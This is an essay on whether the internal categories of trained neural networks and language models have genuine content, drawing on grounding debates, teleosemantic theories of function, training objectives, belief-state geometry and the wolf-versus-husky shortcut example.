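# How training gives meaning to the internal categories of AI systems, and whether that amounts to understanding

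## Internal categories and grounding

Trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, sort their inputs into internal categories that no programmer defined. For example, a language model learns to process the names of cities differently from the names of rivers, only from exposure to text and automatic correction. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such categories are about anything in the world and, if so, what connects them to it. This disagreement bears on the larger question of whether these systems understand anything.

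*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines how a language model asked for the capital of Poland arrives at "Warsaw". Most of the work uses GPT2-medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to the vector step by step, and the list of numbers at any point in this process is called an activation vector. A final operation converts the result into a probability for every token the model could produce next. Merullo and colleagues applied this operation early, after each layer, to see which token would have been most probable if the model had stopped there. It was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19.

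Layer 19's contribution was a vector, so the researchers could extract it and use it elsewhere. They gave the model a nonsense string, "table mug free China" repeated over and over, and used the vector in place of the updates that several late layers would normally have made. "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. Across the whole set of countries, the effect was inconsistent. The correct capital rose on average from roughly tenth place to third, but it came first in only 21.3% of cases. For Armenia, the model predicted Vienna. The vector had little effect in about 37% of cases.

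The experiment cannot show whether the pattern after layer 19 is about Warsaw, the city, or "Warsaw", the word, because its method converts every state into a token. "Beijing" is correct as the capital of China but mistaken as a continuation of the nonsense string, where the next word is "China". Philosophers call what a state is about its content, which determines what would make the state correct or mistaken. A state misrepresents when it keeps its content but fails to fit the world. Until something determines the content of the model's state, nobody can say whether the model correctly named China's capital or continued the text incorrectly.

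### What training leaves behind

An activation vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Researchers speak of a feature when a direction in that space corresponds to a property of the input. If the vectors for city names extend far along a direction *v* and the vectors for river names do not, then the inner product *x·v*, which measures how far a vector *x* extends along *v*, separates cities from rivers. An internal category is a distinction of this kind in a network's activations, usually represented by a direction or a region.

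Unlike activations, the weights do not change with each input. They are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how each layer transforms what it receives. Training adjusts the weights to improve a quantity called the training objective, often a loss, which measures how badly the network did. The first and largest stage of a language model's training, pre-training, uses next-token prediction. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, so the loss is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the changes, and moves on to more text. No step in this procedure is specific to cities, rivers or capitals. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) studies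 mathematically why training nonetheless produces arithmetic of the Poland-to-Warsaw kind, in the case of a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on questions and answers.

Post-training then continues to adjust the weights, using instructions paired with example answers, human judgements about which of two responses is better, or rewards that a program can check. During deployment, when people use the finished system, the weights are normally fixed. The "Warsaw" state arises afresh each time somebody asks about Poland, and only the disposition to produce it persists between conversations.

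*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) surveys how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation", and shows why saying that that state carries information about Warsaw doesn't settle its content. A state carries information about whatever it reliably correlates with. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, so on the informational view they represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a scrap of texture, all at once. The view also doesn't allow for a state to misrepresent something. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side for a cup, but their visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's.

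The state after layer 19 likewise correlates with the city, the word, and the preceding question. Baker and colleagues report that many philosophers count a state as a representation only if the system uses it, which rules out correlations the system doesn't use. The transplanted vector passes this test, since adding it changes the model's later output. But the test can't determine whether the vector represents the city or the word, because both interpretations pass.

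### From the dictionary to the vector

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, raised the same difficulty about an earlier kind of AI program, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no language at all, because every definition would lead only to more meaningless symbols. A purely symbolic program is in the same position as this second learner. People can interpret its symbols, but that meaning is, in his phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

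Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses. A system would form internal copies of what reaches its sensory surfaces and learn to detect the features that distinguish, say, horses from everything else. It would then name the categories it could detect and combine those names to form further meanings. A learner with grounded symbols for "horse" and "stripes" could recognise a zebra on first seeing one, knowing only that a zebra is a striped horse. Harnad suggested neural networks as the mechanism for learning the detectors.

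Language models are neural networks, but many have learned from text alone, much like the reader of the dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) restated the puzzle for these models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They grant that a symbol's shape is arbitrary, whereas training places the vectors of tokens that occur in similar contexts close together. But that closeness reflects how words are used with other words, so the vectors might still not connect to anything outside language. The peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) asks whether a model's states and outputs can be about the world outside language, regardless of how people interpret them. In *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to the preprint, Harnad (2023) objected that the change from symbols to vectors matters little, because the notation of vector algebra is itself a set of arbitrary symbols and a computer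 can carry out the algebra without any of it meaning anything. The two papers disagree about how much vectors differ from symbols, but the dictionary problem applies to language models on either view.

Both versions depend on a contrast between intrinsic meaning, which a state has independently of any interpreter, and meaning that interpreters assign to it. If ants wandering over sand leave a trail in the shape of a word, the trail means something only because a passer-by can read it. Merullo and colleagues also assigned a meaning to their vector when they labelled it a function that fetches capital cities. The label may be useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but that does not yet show that the vector has intrinsic meaning.

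Most people know about enriched uranium only because others told them, but as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, their thoughts are still about uranium. Similarly, a model could depend on human writers for every connection it has with the world and still have internal states whose content does not depend on anyone interpreting them.

### Five things called grounding

"Grounding" has several meanings in the literature, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. Referential grounding connects a representation (a state or sign with content) to the thing in the world it is about. The word "Paris" and a street map of Paris are both referentially grounded in the city. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word or concept to representations of perception and movement, such as the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick for "football". Relational grounding links words to other words. A learner who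 accepts that bachelors are unmarried males has some relational grounding for "bachelor".

The remaining two kinds of grounding come from the study of conversation and from engineering. Two speakers achieve communicative grounding when they make sure they mean the same thing, for instance when one asks the other to repeat a garbled remark. Epistemic grounding connects an expression with a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had epistemic grounding because it took a patient's symptoms, searched a base of rules about blood infections, and proposed a diagnosis.

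Coelho Mollo and Millière treat referential grounding, their name for a representation's connection to the world, however it arises, as central. They reach this view by ruling out the other kinds of grounding. Linking "bachelor" to "unmarried" only connects words to other words. A knowledge base consists of further representations, whose own meaning needs explaining. Conversation can align what two speakers mean only if they already mean something. Even sensorimotor grounding, on their account, connects one set of representations to another. If a model matched its vector for "dog" to a vector computed from photographs, we would still need to explain what the second vector was about. They make a small exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit, but hold that everything else must connect to the world somewhere.

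The treatment of sensorimotor grounding seems unfair to Harnad. In his 1990 paper, the link between a sensory detector and a horse is causal and built up through a history of dealings with horses, not just a link between one inner item and another. In his 2023 reply, he agrees that the whole problem concerns words and their referents, but adds that a system must be able to recognise and handle some of those referents directly. By his count, around 1,000 words grounded in that way would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary, but those 1,000 cannot themselves be grounded through definitions. Both sides therefore agree that reference needs explaining, but they disagree about whether a system can have it without senses and a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can, provided that its states carry information about the world and that training selected them for doing so.

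Rhee (2026) makes a different complaint in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, that the usual picture of reference is too simple. That picture links one word to one object, whereas a speaker who refers to Paris can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections, and carry on the conversation. Rhee argues that any referential grounding in a language model would have to come through relational structure, because human dealings with the world reach the model only as traces in text. This usefully corrects the idea that relational grounding can be set aside once referential grounding is judged the more important kind. But it concerns how a model might come to refer, and relations among vectors, however dense, still need something to make them about Paris.

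### Content, mattering and understanding

Three questions often come up together in this debate, and a good answer to one can look like an answer to all three.

The question about Warsaw and "Warsaw" is whether an internal state has content, which can also be asked of something as simple as an edge detector in the visual cortex. The content may be neither Warsaw nor "Warsaw". In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien", because training may favour distinctions that help with prediction or reward without matching any human concept. The state after layer 19 could then have a definite content for which English has no word.

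Does anything matter to the system by its own standards, and not only by those of a designer or user? It matters to a cat stalking a mouse where the mouse goes. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) bases its notion of grounding on cases like this, in which an organism first has a "concern-laden" encounter with the world and words later attach to that encounter. On that view, a system with no such encounters has no grounding, however well it handles language. The description fits cats, but turning it into a definition of grounding is a bigger step, because it makes having content depend on things mattering to the system. Edge detectors appear to have content although nothing matters to them. Cojocariu could reply that an edge detector belongs to an animal to which a great deal matters. A language model's vectors don't obviously belong to anything of that kind.

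John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, which Harnad took as his starting point, was about whether a system understands, and on almost anyone's view understanding requires more than content. Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether AI systems understand. They write in the 2026 post that having states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. In 1990, Harnad allowed that even a system that could identify and describe everything its symbols refer to might lack subjective meaning. In 2023, he wrote more bluntly that language models do not understand the words they produce and that those words "mean nothing to them". These are two claims, one about understanding and one about what the words are to the system, and an argument about reference alone would establish neither.

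## Representation fixed by a history of selection

Smoke carries information about fire because the two usually occur together, whether or not anyone interprets the smoke. Correlation is therefore an attractive starting point for a theory of content that does not rely on interpreters. But correlation alone cannot explain how a state could misrepresent something, as the example of the image-flipping glasses showed. Teleosemantic theories try to solve this problem by making content depend on a state's selected function, the effect that explains why evolution or learning kept states of that kind.

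### From correlation to function

On the crudest causal theory of mental content, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* challenges this theory with the case of someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Cats cause the observer's cat-state, but now a newspaper has caused it too, so the theory implies that the state is about cats or crumpled newspaper and that the observer has made no mistake. Any other apparent error would count as correct for the same reason. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem.

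Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same problem for the claim that large AI models come to represent a single underlying reality as they grow. The evidence is that different models arrange the same inputs in similar patterns. But if an activation occurs for dogs and also for horses in poor light, finding a similar activation in a second model doesn't settle whether either one represents only dogs or both dogs and badly lit horses.

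Tightening the correlation between a state and its object doesn't explain how the state could be mistaken, because a state that cannot occur without its object is never wrong about it. Fred Dretske, whose work on information shaped this debate, said that one state indicates another only if, given certain background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A doorbell that only people ring indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels began ringing it too, the bell would stop indicating a visitor rather than indicate one falsely.

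Requiring that the system use the state is not enough either, if "use" means only what later processes do with it, because they do the same thing when the state occurs in error. The person who mistook the newspaper for a cat might well call to it, as they would to a real cat. To count that as a mistake, a theory must distinguish what a state does from what it is for.

Biologists distinguish a part's function from its other effects. A heart too deformed to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, while the thumping noise that every healthy heart makes is not a function. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is an effect it has that also explains why it is there. This definition is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him letting go, his grip conducts the current and persists because of it, but conducting electricity is not its function.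 In 1991 Karen Neander defined biological function in terms of natural selection. On her definition, the function of a part of an organism is whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part.

A function of this kind depends on past selection, so a present failure cannot remove it. If a state has the function of occurring when a cat is present, it keeps that function when a newspaper triggers it, and so it misrepresents the newspaper as a cat. An exact duplicate of a person, assembled by accident a moment ago, would at first have no states with content, because it would have no such history. The function sets a standard only in a modest sense, since saying that a heart is supposed to pump describes how hearts came to be there and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

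### What the frog's state is about

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses toads to illustrate teleosemantics. Toads with states that responded to small, dark, moving things caught more flies, so natural selection favoured those states. On the teleosemantic view, the states therefore represent small, dark, moving things.

The frog's history of selection fits "fly", "frog food" and "small, dark, moving thing" about equally well as the meaning of its internal state. These meanings differ on when the state is mistaken. When the frog snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it, the state is mistaken if it means "fly" or "frog food" but correct if it means "small, dark, moving thing". When the frog snaps at an edible beetle, the state is mistaken only if it means "fly".

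Fodor argued that functions cannot settle whether a frog's detector represents flies or small, dark, flying things. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) presents his complaint, if all and only flies are small, dark, flying things, then a device for detecting one seems biologically identical to a device for detecting the other. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, so it can distinguish properties that always occur together. For example, hearts always pumped and thumped together, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive. This reply counts against "fly" as what the detector represents, since any equally nourishing insect would benefit the frog as much.

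A history of selection does not decide whether the frog represents "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog got food by detecting small, dark, moving things, and both properties helped to cause its success. Neander made the general point with a gene in antelopes that alters the shape of haemoglobin and so increases oxygen uptake. This lets the antelope reach higher ground, where richer summer pasture improves its health and its chances of breeding. Selection favoured the gene because of the whole chain, so the gene's function seems to include every link. A theory of content needs some further reason to pick one. The same choice arises for the state that precedes "Warsaw" in a language model, where the word corresponds to the small, dark, moving thing and the city to the food.

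### Consumers, causes and learning

Ruth Millikan determines what a representation means by looking at its consumer, the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. In the frog, one consumer is the digestive system. Millikan asks what had to be true in the past for the frog's internal state to help that consumer do its job. Tongue-snaps fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the state that triggers the snap means "frog food". Oxygen and gravity were also necessary, but she excludes them because they don't explain how using the state led to success.

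This approach has the awkward consequence that a creature can represent something it cannot detect. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures among whom a mutation produces a brain state that occurs in response to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy the sensation and climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way", although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them around a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She points out that being nutritious is invisible too, and asks how an animal could represent food if it could represent only what affects its senses.

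Neander holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to. A system can have the function of responding to something only if its ancestors could respond to it. Frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to nutritional value, so the frog's state means "small, dark, moving thing". By the same reasoning, the kimu's state means "red". These states can still misrepresent. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things.

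Neander also has to explain why the state is about the object and not the light that reaches the eye, since the frog responds to both. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light as a way of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Her theory fits how vision scientists describe early perception better than Millikan's does, but it fits less well with thought that is further from perception. A thought about tomorrow, for example, is not caused by tomorrow. Neander's theory covers only perceptual states and leaves open how more abstract contents develop from them.

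For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and in many cases it acquires that function during an individual's life. He came to stress learning because of some marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria's magnets could then be misrepresenting where the oxygen-free water is or correctly representing the local magnetic field, and nothing in the bacteria's history decides which. Dretske suggested in 1986 that an animal represents a thing itself only if it can learn new signs of that thing without limit, because then there is no fixed list of signs that its state could be about instead.

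Barry Loewer replied that an animal stops learning when it dies, and its list of signs is then complete. For a network whose weights no longer change, the list is complete when training ends. Dretske's condition also denied content to innate perception, and by 1988 he required learning only for contents that explain behaviour. Even so, his work allowed for functions that arise within a single life, and evolution alone could not give a trained network a function.

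In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) describes how evolution, learning and an organism's own persistence can each stabilise a behaviour. An outcome has what he calls a stabilised function if producing it has contributed to the evolutionary success of systems of that kind, has contributed through learning to the system's disposition to produce it, or, for organisms only, has directly helped the individual persist. In one experiment he describes, people gained 100 points for touching one circle on a screen and lost 100 for touching another that overlapped it. Feedback taught them to touch mainly the part of the rewarding circle outside the overlap, and touching that part became a function of their movements through learning, not evolution. The three processes can also conflict. When a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres, pressing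 the lever gains a function through learning even though it doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce.

Shea adds that the system must produce the outcome robustly, from different starting points and despite interference. He illustrates this with a device that travels along a line to a target. One internal quantity, *r*, varies with the device's position, and another, *t*, is fixed. The difference *t* − *r* sets the speed of the wheels and falls to zero at the target, where the device stops. The correlation between *r* and position explains how the device reaches the target from wherever it starts, so the device exploits this correspondence. On Shea's account, content comes from combining an exploited correspondence with a function. Learning can supply the function whether or not learning is a kind of selection, which matters for neural networks.

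### Whether gradient descent selects

A network's weights are usually corrected by gradient descent, which replaces the list of all the weights, *w*, with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*) at each step, where *L* is the loss. The gradient, ∇*L*, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and the small number η sets the size of the step. The gradient is normally calculated from a random sample of the training data at each step.

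To train a network by selection, an engineer could copy it a hundred times, alter each copy at random, keep the ten with the lowest loss, and copy those. Gradient descent instead works on a single network and computes the correction directly.

Several writers count training as selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls it a form of artificial selection because weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to last, as are traits that improve fitness. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as selection, but notes the objection that its variation is not fully random because the gradient biases it. Natural selection could still work if mutations were biased in a useful direction, so the bias seems a smaller problem than the lack of alternatives to select among, since each gradient step produces only one new version of the network.

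*Learning and Selection* (2008) argues for a narrow definition of selection, adapted from Hull, Langman and Glenn. Selection requires repeated copying, with variation, in which differences between the items cause some to leave more copies than others. Waves that grind down the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones are only sorting them, and nobody would conclude that hardness is *for* withstanding waves. On this account, a copy must share properties with its original, exist because of it, and have those shared properties because the original had them. Successive versions of a network during training plausibly count as copies, but each version has exactly one successor, so none leaves more copies than another.

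Some learning comes closer to the definition of selection. A pigeon that gets food by pecking a button pecks it more often, while its other behaviours become rarer. According to *Learning and Selection*, reading in a book that Paris is the capital of France is different, because the reader need not have considered and rejected any other city. Language models fall between these cases. A model also learns about capitals from text, but its probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so a training step that makes "Warsaw" more probable makes the alternatives less probable overall. The possible tokens therefore compete, but they are all outputs of one network and none of them has descendants.

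The population might instead be inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random weights at the start of training as a stock of variation, in which gradient descent strengthens helpful patterns and weakens the rest. This fits the broader theory of function that Garson (2016) defends in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, which does not require copying. On this theory, a trait's function is the activity that helped its bearer reproduce or last better than others in the same population. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) describes a population as individuals that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Rocks that have no effect on how quickly their neighbours wear away would not form a population. Patterns of weights might form one, because a pattern that already predicts capitals well leaves little error for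 a second pattern to correct.

Retention is probably the best case for calling gradient descent selection in a literal sense, but it doesn't explain how the retained patterns come to exist. Many useful patterns are absent at the start, and gradient descent builds them through thousands of small changes. It is also unclear what counts as one pattern, since any group of weights could qualify. *Learning and Selection* argues that anyone who calls a learning process selection must say what reproduces. Someone who relies on retention must likewise say what the network retains.

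Training resembles evolution more in how it keeps a pattern than in how it creates one. A gradient step changes the network because a calculation predicts that the change will reduce the loss, before the changed network has produced any output. Once a pattern exists, its effects feed into every later calculation, and later steps tend to undo it if it makes predictions worse on new samples. A pattern's past effects therefore help explain why it persists. Some philosophers of biology already base a trait's function on its recent history rather than its origin, since a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying.

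Shea's account can accommodate this without calling it selection. He allows that an outcome close to the target can make a system more likely to hit the target later. For example, a model that gives the right answer, "Warsaw", a probability of 0.1 is partly right, and the correction raises that probability. The teleosemantic case for trained networks is therefore stronger if it relies on feedback rather than on a resemblance to Darwinian evolution. When Coelho Mollo and Millière write that language models undergo selection pressures during learning, it is safer to read the phrase as referring to feedback. Anyone who holds that only differential copying creates functions will reject the teleosemantic case on either reading.

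A theory that explains content without presupposing minds cannot rely on the intentions of the engineers who choose the training loss, so Shea sets designed functions aside. But when a psychologist trains a pigeon to peck a button by connecting it to food, the pigeon's learning still gives its pecking a function of its own. Engineers also don't normally choose the direction in activation space that separates cities from rivers. The problem is harder to avoid on Millikan's account, in which new beliefs get their functions from belief-forming mechanisms that natural selection produced. The corresponding mechanism in a network is a training algorithm that people designed, so functions derived from it would ultimately come from its designers.

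### How representation begins

Even if training can give an internal state a function, that function may not explain how the system came to represent anything in the first place. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics explains which content a state has only in a system that is already organised to use such states. Wu accepts that natural selection presupposes no representation, but argues that a teleosemantic explanation applies only if the state already guides behaviour within a system set up to be guided by it, which leaves the origin of such systems unexplained. Wu finds the same pattern in several other theories of mind, and presents it as a limit on what they explain rather than a refutation of them.

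This seems right as a claim about what teleosemantics set out to do. The suggestion that teleosemantics must assume representation to explain it is less convincing. Millikan's consumers need not be cognitive systems, and they include a frog's stomach. Suppose that in some early organism a chemical change happened to trigger movement away from acid, and that organisms with this link survived more often. A chemist could describe both the change and its use without mentioning representation, and selection could begin to act on them. Wu might answer that the organism only reacts. Wu's argument concerns a more demanding kind of state, whose use is sensitive to what the state is about and whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. In that case, the disagreement is partly about how much a state must do to be a representation.

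In a related dispute before Wu's paper, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin claimed that teleosemantics explains a relation between organisms and the world that is poorer than content. Mann and Pain (2022) replied in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that this objection works only if teleosemantics has to meet two separate criteria. The first is that contents can be true or false. The second, intensionality, is roughly that it matters how a state presents its object, for example, whether someone thinks of a city as Warsaw or as the capital of Poland.

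Neural networks make Wu's question more concrete. Before training, the weights are random, and later layers do nothing useful with the activations of earlier ones. Training changes all the layers together until the later ones depend on distinctions made in the earlier ones. The organisation that Wu says teleosemantics takes for granted develops during this process, and researchers can study how by saving the weights at intervals. Wu would still ask whether the result is more than a statistical encoding, a compressed record of regularities in the data. By Wu's test, it is more only if later processing is sensitive to what a state is about and not merely to its position among other states. Applying that test to the state that precedes "Warsaw" requires a way to tell whether the network is tracking the city or only the patterns in which its name occurs.

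## What a training objective makes a network distinguish

The differences that were useful in training partly determine whether a network tracks a city or only the patterns in which the city's name occurs. Pre-training lowers the average loss on the next token. We can calculate from the statistics of the text how much that loss would rise if the network treated two contexts alike.

### The cost of merging two contexts

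The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log *q* over a text of *N* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *q*(*xₜ* | *cₜ*)

Here *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token *xₜ* after its context *cₜ*, the text before it. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, so a model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. The expected loss after a context is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies *p* with which each token follows that context. The loss that remains is the entropy, *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), which no model can remove because the text itself is unpredictable.

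Suppose a text contains only two contexts, "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet", equally often, and the next token is always "is" or "are". The probabilities of "is" and "are" are (0.9, 0.1) after the singular and (0.1, 0.9) after the plural. A network that separates the contexts can reduce its loss to 0.47 bits per prediction. A network with the same activations after both contexts must make the same prediction after both. The best such prediction is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which gives a loss of 1 bit. Merging the two contexts therefore raises the lowest possible loss by about 0.53 bits per prediction.

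If the plural context is instead "the key to the cabinets", and careless writers make the probabilities there (0.8, 0.2), the average loss is 0.595 bits with separate predictions and 0.610 bits with the best shared prediction, (0.85, 0.15). Merging the two contexts adds only about 0.014 bits, roughly a thirty-seventh of what it added in the first case.

The cost of merging is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

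JSD(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *H*(½*p*₁ + ½*p*₂) − ½*H*(*p*₁) − ½*H*(*p*₂)

The average extra loss from treating two equally common contexts as the same is zero when each token is equally likely to follow either one, and one bit when no token ever follows both. If one context is more common, the two are weighted by their relative frequencies instead of equally. The effect on the total loss also depends on how often the pair occurs, so a sharp difference between two rare contexts may matter less than a slight difference between two common ones.

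Gradient descent responds to this divergence without computing it. A change in the weights that moves the two activation vectors apart, and lets later layers use the gap, can lower the loss by up to that amount. If a later step starts to close the gap, the loss rises and the next gradient points towards reopening it. When the divergence is zero, separating the vectors can't lower the loss in this way, but they can still differ. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) read the value of a single input digit from the activations of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Finding a distinction in a network therefore doesn't show that training created or preserved it.

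When training kept a distinction because it lowered the loss, a teleosemanticist has a candidate for the distinction's selected function. This settles little about content, because the state that separates "key" from "keys" saves the same 0.53 bits whether it represents the number of keys or the form of a noun.

### Distinctions that matter later

Two contexts can have identical next-token probabilities and still need different treatment. For example, a process might print 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. Someone who starts reading partway through and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next, while someone who sees "10" cannot tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both readers should give 0 and 1 equal probability, so merging their situations would not worsen predictions of the next digit. But if that digit is 0, the first reader can be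 certain that another 0 follows, and the second can be certain that a 1 follows.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this process to introduce belief states. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state of the process, given the tokens so far. The term is technical and doesn't imply that anyone believes anything. If *η* lists these probabilities, then on seeing token *x* an ideal predictor replaces it with

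*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while printing *x*, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives a more general definition, on which a belief state is any summary of the context that is as good as the whole context for predicting everything that follows.

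A network that carries a single summary forward from token to token has to distinguish "01" from "10". It is less obvious that a transformer must, because it can look back at the earlier tokens at every step. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to find out. One was trained on data from Mess3, a process with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the model's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. The match improved gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

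Mess3 is a weak test of whether the model represents more than next-token prediction requires, because its belief states also differ in their next-token predictions. The researchers therefore used a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. Much of it was missing from the final layer, where the model produces its next-token prediction.

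The training objective alone does not determine this arrangement. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The architecture also affects the arrangement. A belief state is updated one step at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism adds up separate contributions from earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) predicted from this restriction that the activations just after attention would form a different fractal, and found it. The next part of the network then converted that fractal into the belief-state pattern.

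These transformers were tiny, and the processes they were trained on had at most five hidden states and three tokens. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained language models, including Qwen3.5-9B. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from one of 40 artificial processes, 30 of them newly designed, without changing its weights. Late in the prompt, linear maps recovered the belief states from the activations with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained information about belief states that next-token probabilities could not explain. When the researchers changed the activations to match another belief state, the next-token predictions shifted accordingly.

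Balcells and colleagues chose processes that had distinctive geometry and that the models predicted well, and they acknowledge that the models might represent something else from which belief states happen to be readable. They also leave open whether the extra information affects predictions beyond the next token, which would make it worth keeping. If the result holds, it complicates the teleosemantic account, because no training step could have favoured a state for tracking a process that did not yet exist. The state would have to get any function it has from a general ability to track hidden sources, much as new beliefs, on Millikan's theory, get their functions from the mechanisms that form them.

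### Labels, text and reward

An image classifier can use the same loss, with the image as the context and a human label in place of the next token. Representing two images identically then does not raise the loss if people give them the same label. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs cannot lower its loss by separating sleeping dogs from running ones at its last layer. If the labels were "asleep" and "awake", the network would need that distinction, and the difference between cats and dogs would matter only as far as it helped with the new task.

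Text prediction favours many more distinctions, because anything that affects what people write next helps to predict it. This includes facts, grammar, a writer's dialect, the mood of a scene, and whether a document is a recipe or a contract. The loss weights each distinction by how often it occurs and how much it changes the wording, and practical importance matters only through these two factors. Confusing an edible mushroom with a deadly one adds little to the loss if people write about both in similar words.

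In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. How much reward the agent loses by treating two situations alike depends on what it should do in each. Suppose it meets two situations equally often and earns one point for the right move. If jumping is right in both, the agent loses nothing by treating them alike, however different they look. If jumping is right in one and waiting is right in the other, an agent that treats them alike earns half a point on average instead of one.

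None of these objectives can make a network distinguish two properties that always occur together in the training data, because the network gets the same loss or reward whichever one it uses. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a property that accompanies the intended one during training but not elsewhere.

### The wolf and the snow

The best-known example of a shortcut comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

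The team chose the photographs to produce a bad classifier, though people often retell this as an accident. The example therefore shows that a shortcut can arise, but not how often one arises in ordinary training. The trained part was also very simple. It computed a weighted score from features that an existing image network had already learned from other data. The team then tested whether people would notice that the classifier was bad. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it at first, and only 3 did after seeing which parts of the pictures had driven its answers.

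On an account like Millikan's, what a high score represented depends on what had to be true for the use of the score to succeed. In training, printing "wolf" succeeded when the photograph was labelled "wolf", and it had that label because it showed a wolf. Success did not require snow, since printing "wolf" for a wolf on bare grass would have lowered the loss just as well. The score therefore means "wolf", and a high score for a husky in the snow misrepresents the husky as a wolf.

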